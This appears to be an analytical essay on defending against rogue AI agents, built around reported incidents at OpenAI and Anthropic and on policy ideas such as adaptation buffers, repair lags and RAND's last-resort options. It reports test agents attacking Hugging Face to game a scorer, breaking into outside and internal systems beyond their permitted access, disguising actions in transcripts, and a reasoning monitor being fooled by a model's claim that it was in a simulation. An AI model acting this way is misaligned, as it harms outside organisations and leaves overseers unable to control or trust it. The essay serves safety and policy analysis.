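OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

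In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

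Most of the agents already had the right answers, because they had worked out how the test generated them. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. By 13 July agents had run commands on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face concluded that agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster.

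Better AI on the defenders' side had little to do with how the attack ended. By the morning of 12 July many of the test runs had finished, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The remaining agents had found nothing useful for fooling the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Hugging Face's security team also detected the intruders and shut them out. OpenAI (2026) notes that the team was using its own open-source models for containment and forensic work, so Hugging Face's defenders probably had weaker AI than the attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials.

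Agents in OpenAI's tests then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The company began stopping the runs only after an alert on 19 July. It connected the runs to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and later locked away the weights of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week of the attack, so their account doesn't cover the earlier failures or OpenAI's response. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguises were minor, but investigators rely on those transcripts to find out what happened.

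### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents involved far fewer agents, and the company learned of them only afterwards. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

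The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
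| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task |

Only the internal research model is known to have stopped because of what it found out. That may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran the test from intermediate points. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the others seem to have just ended.

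Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught them. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A strong AI system that monitors another can therefore adopt the other's mistakes.

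### Control mattered more than the lead

At both companies, the agents were running on machines their developer controlled, in tests that would eventually end, and OpenAI could stop the runs. If one of these models had copied its weights to a machine elsewhere, nobody could have stopped that copy from running. Defenders also wouldn't have had a capability lead over it, at least until a developer finished a stronger model.

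Supporters can reply that none of these models escaped, and that agents on the open internet will mostly have to use weaker ones. That seems right. Developers are also making some progress on the behaviour. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. A 30% rate is still far too high to count those models as reliable defenders.

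An outmatched agent might still attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an agent expecting to be deleted has little to lose from an attempt that will probably fail. An agent might also overestimate its chances, or want something much smaller than victory, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. By then OpenAI will presumably have a stronger model, but how well it protects the people under attack depends on whether they have it too.

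### Owning a strong model and protecting a hospital with it

Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and it has its own security team, but it had to use whatever open-source models it had to investigate an attack by frontier models. It gained access to OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders only afterwards. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. A hospital, small firm or household would have started from a much worse position.

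The best reason to believe that protection will reach such places is that defenders often don't have to deliver it to each one separately. A company that uses a frontier model to repair a phone's software can send the repair to everyone who owns that phone. A cloud provider can monitor a small firm's servers without the firm hiring anybody. This way, defenders can protect millions of people who have never heard of the model involved.

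This leaves out anyone who isn't connected to such a provider, and they can account for much of the harm. Suppose agents attack 1,000 hospitals. A strong model protects 900, and agents break into 1% of those each year. The other 100 have no such protection, and agents break into 10% of them each year. That makes 9 break-ins at protected hospitals and 10 at unprotected ones.

| Change | Break-ins per year |
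|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| A perfect model for the 900 protected hospitals | 10 |
| The existing model for all 1,000 hospitals | 10 |

In this example, extending today's protection to the last 100 hospitals does as much good as inventing a perfect model that protects only the other 900. The example overstates the perfect model's benefit, because agents that can't get into those 900 will probably spend more time on the last 100.

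Even defenders with excellent AI may not be free to use it, a problem the researcher Steven Byrnes raised in a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AI. People who run well-behaved systems have to obey the law, agree with one another and decide how far to trust their own AI, while a rogue system has none of these restraints. Byrnes was writing about systems much more powerful than a fraud agent on a hijacked computer, but defenders trying to remove such an agent face the same restraints, including the law against entering other people's machines.

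In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most need help. They want experts to use AI to look for security flaws in these organisations, as experts already do for technology companies, and to be paid for reporting what they find. They consider existing efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI important but insufficient. The tools for much of this work already exist, so what is missing is mainly money and staff assigned to do it.

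### Adaptation buffers

If protection has to spread through thousands of organisations, a lead is most useful as time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can keep track of the few developers able to train the world's strongest model. It is much less likely to succeed in permanently restricting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because that ability keeps getting cheaper to obtain after someone first achieves it.

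The buffer for an ability starts when people can clearly see that it is coming and ends when it becomes widely available. Toner would make the buffer start earlier through better forecasts and end later through modest delays to the release of new abilities. The UK AI Security Institute similarly treats the lag it measured as time for defenders to prepare.

Much of what Toner wants people to do with the buffer doesn't involve AI. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect and help them rework their security. Governments could also plan for recovery after a large attack, or stockpile protective equipment in case of a pandemic. In a footnote, Toner considers the argument that a GPT-6-level defence will stop GPT-5-level attacks. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one way to use the buffer rather than a reason to rely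 on the lead.

Toner writes about people who misuse AI and excludes the danger of AI systems taking control, because society has no experience of adapting to something more capable than itself. Some rogue agents resemble the first problem and others the second. A moderately capable agent that funds itself through fraud poses much the same problem as a criminal gang using the same model, and the same preparations would help against both. Those preparations might do little against a rogue agent running on a stolen frontier model.

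*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society should adapt to dangerous AI abilities as well as try to limit them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that successful hardening protects against every kind of attacker, including a hostile state or a company that wants to seize power.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can depend on making those models well-behaved or restricting access to them.

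Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. If so, hospitals will also be slow to adopt better defences. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Slow adoption may protect people's jobs from AI for some years, but it also gives attackers longer to exploit old systems.

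### A six-month lag and a nine-month repair

A lead protects defenders only if they finish hardening their systems against each new ability before rogue agents gain it. Suppose a new hacking ability appears in frontier models every three months, and rogue agents gain each one six months later. A hospital needs nine months from the day an ability appears in frontier models to protect itself against it. The hospital is then exposed to each ability for three months, so once rogue agents gain the first one, it is always exposed to at least one.

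| Ability | Frontier models gain it | Rogue agents gain it | The hospital is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| B | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
| C | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| D | Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 18 |

The hospital is exposed to each ability for three months, which is the repair time minus the lag. In month 9 it closes the way in that ability A opened, but rogue agents gain ability B that same month. From month 6 onwards the hospital is never safe, even though it completes every repair and the defenders' lead never shrinks.

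If new abilities appeared every month instead, the hospital would be vulnerable to three of them at any time. Faster frontier progress therefore makes this hospital less safe unless it also speeds up the repair. This is a problem for the view that developers should hurry in order to protect people.

The example assumes the hospital can work on several repairs at once. If its small IT team has to finish one before starting the next, it completes A in month 9, B in month 18 and C in month 27. The exposure grows from three months for A to nine for B and fifteen for C.

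In the earlier example, where defenders take a week to find each copy, the population of agents doubles every eight days. Over three months it would double about eleven times, if it didn't run out of machines.

Cutting the repair time from nine months to five would end the exposure with a month to spare. Lengthening the lag to ten months would do the same, as long as the repair time didn't grow with it. A more powerful frontier model makes no difference unless it changes one of these two numbers. It might well help defenders find and fix flaws sooner, but a hospital that can shut down its scanners only twice a year will still install the update late.

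History gives some reason to hope that defenders can keep up. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted the tools, often with better access to the software they were testing, and computer security improved. But the transition to a networked world was rough, and at one point teenagers could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Defenders had years to recover from that, whereas the current lag gives them a few months for each ability.

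### Last resorts against agents that have already spread

A lead can also help by letting defenders remove agents faster than they multiply. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, examines three options the United States could pursue alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

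One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse. The pulse might knock out the power grids that people depend on while buildings shielded the computers inside them. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

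Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but a complete shutdown would be hard. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and many large companies have private networks. The easiest target is probably the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations running its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

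Vermeer's remaining option is to fight AI with AI. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete its copies. Defenders would have an important advantage because they could give their programs whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines where it could. But defenders might have to loosen the restrictions on their programs to win, and the programs might then escape control themselves.

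Vermeer rates AI tools as more promising than the other two options, but concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. Governments should therefore plan joint responses before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it doesn't show that defenders would fail against a small population of rogue agents. No government would shut down the internet to stop agents that steal a few million dollars a year, so a population that keeps its damage modest is unlikely to face such last resorts.

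Defenders also have to know what is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. In the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public, even though OpenAI had the agents' records on its own machines.

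### How much harm is tolerable

People already tolerate a lot of crime. Banks write off some fraud every year because preventing the last of it would cost more than it saved, and hardly anyone proposes shutting down the internet to stop criminals from using it. If rogue agents add only a little to the harm crime already does, it may be reasonable to tolerate that too.

Very different dangers can have the same average loss. Suppose that in one world rogue agents steal $3 billion every year. In another they usually do no harm, but each year there is a one in a thousand chance that they cause a catastrophe costing $3 trillion. The average loss is $3 billion a year in both. In the first world, insurers can spread the cost and defenders can learn from every theft. In the second, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens for 20 years, and everyone may conclude that the defenders' lead is working.

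A lead that reduces most harms can be quite inadequate for a harm that must never happen, so the repair example has different consequences in these two worlds. Three months of exposure to ordinary theft means some additional theft. If each exposure instead carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and a new exposure begins every three months, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 33%.

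Small harms can also serve as warnings, which is a reason to tolerate some of them, or at least not to despair when they occur. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as a "warning shot" and says it should slow the growth of capabilities when safeguards can't keep up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, also calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but suggests it might be the last one. Later agents could hide their actions better or do more damage the first time.

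Whether a level of harm is tolerable also depends on who has to tolerate it. On 27 June the decision to let a misbehaving test continue fell to whoever was on call at OpenAI, and two weeks later Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. The developers who choose how fast to build more capable models are rarely the people who will lose their savings or have an operation cancelled. They can reasonably judge what their models are able to do, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many break-ins a hospital should tolerate.

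Elected governments have a better claim to decide, though they may do it badly. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against emergency powers that restrict AI companies before any harm has occurred and bypass the usual democratic process. They would rather legislators fund resilience, though they admit that the American government hasn't been good at this. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. Such a law could have helped at OpenAI in July, but it can't help with an open-weight model running on somebody else's machine.

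### Where the doubt lies for each threshold

For self-funding, the weakest premise is that the remaining harm is tolerable. Frontier AI can push down the price of honest work without anybody aiming it at rogue agents, but lower prices don't stop agents from stealing. A bank may sensibly write off $40 a day in fraud, yet that could be enough to keep an agent running, and the bank would then be tolerating whatever else the agent does. Identity checks make self-funding harder, though Mythos 5 got round one during its test. It needed a phone number to open an email account, tried and failed to find the money for one, and used a free email service instead.

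For damaging cyberattacks, the most doubtful premises are that defenders use their best models where the harm would occur and that repairs finish within the lag. A large cloud company can probably satisfy both, but a hospital with a nine-month repair cycle can't, even if the lead lasts for decades.

The greatest doubt about persistence is whether defenders can remove copies faster than agents make them, especially from devices whose owners don't respond. It is fairly safe to assume that defenders have the strongest models when agents run on cheap hardware, but not when an agent is already running on a frontier model.
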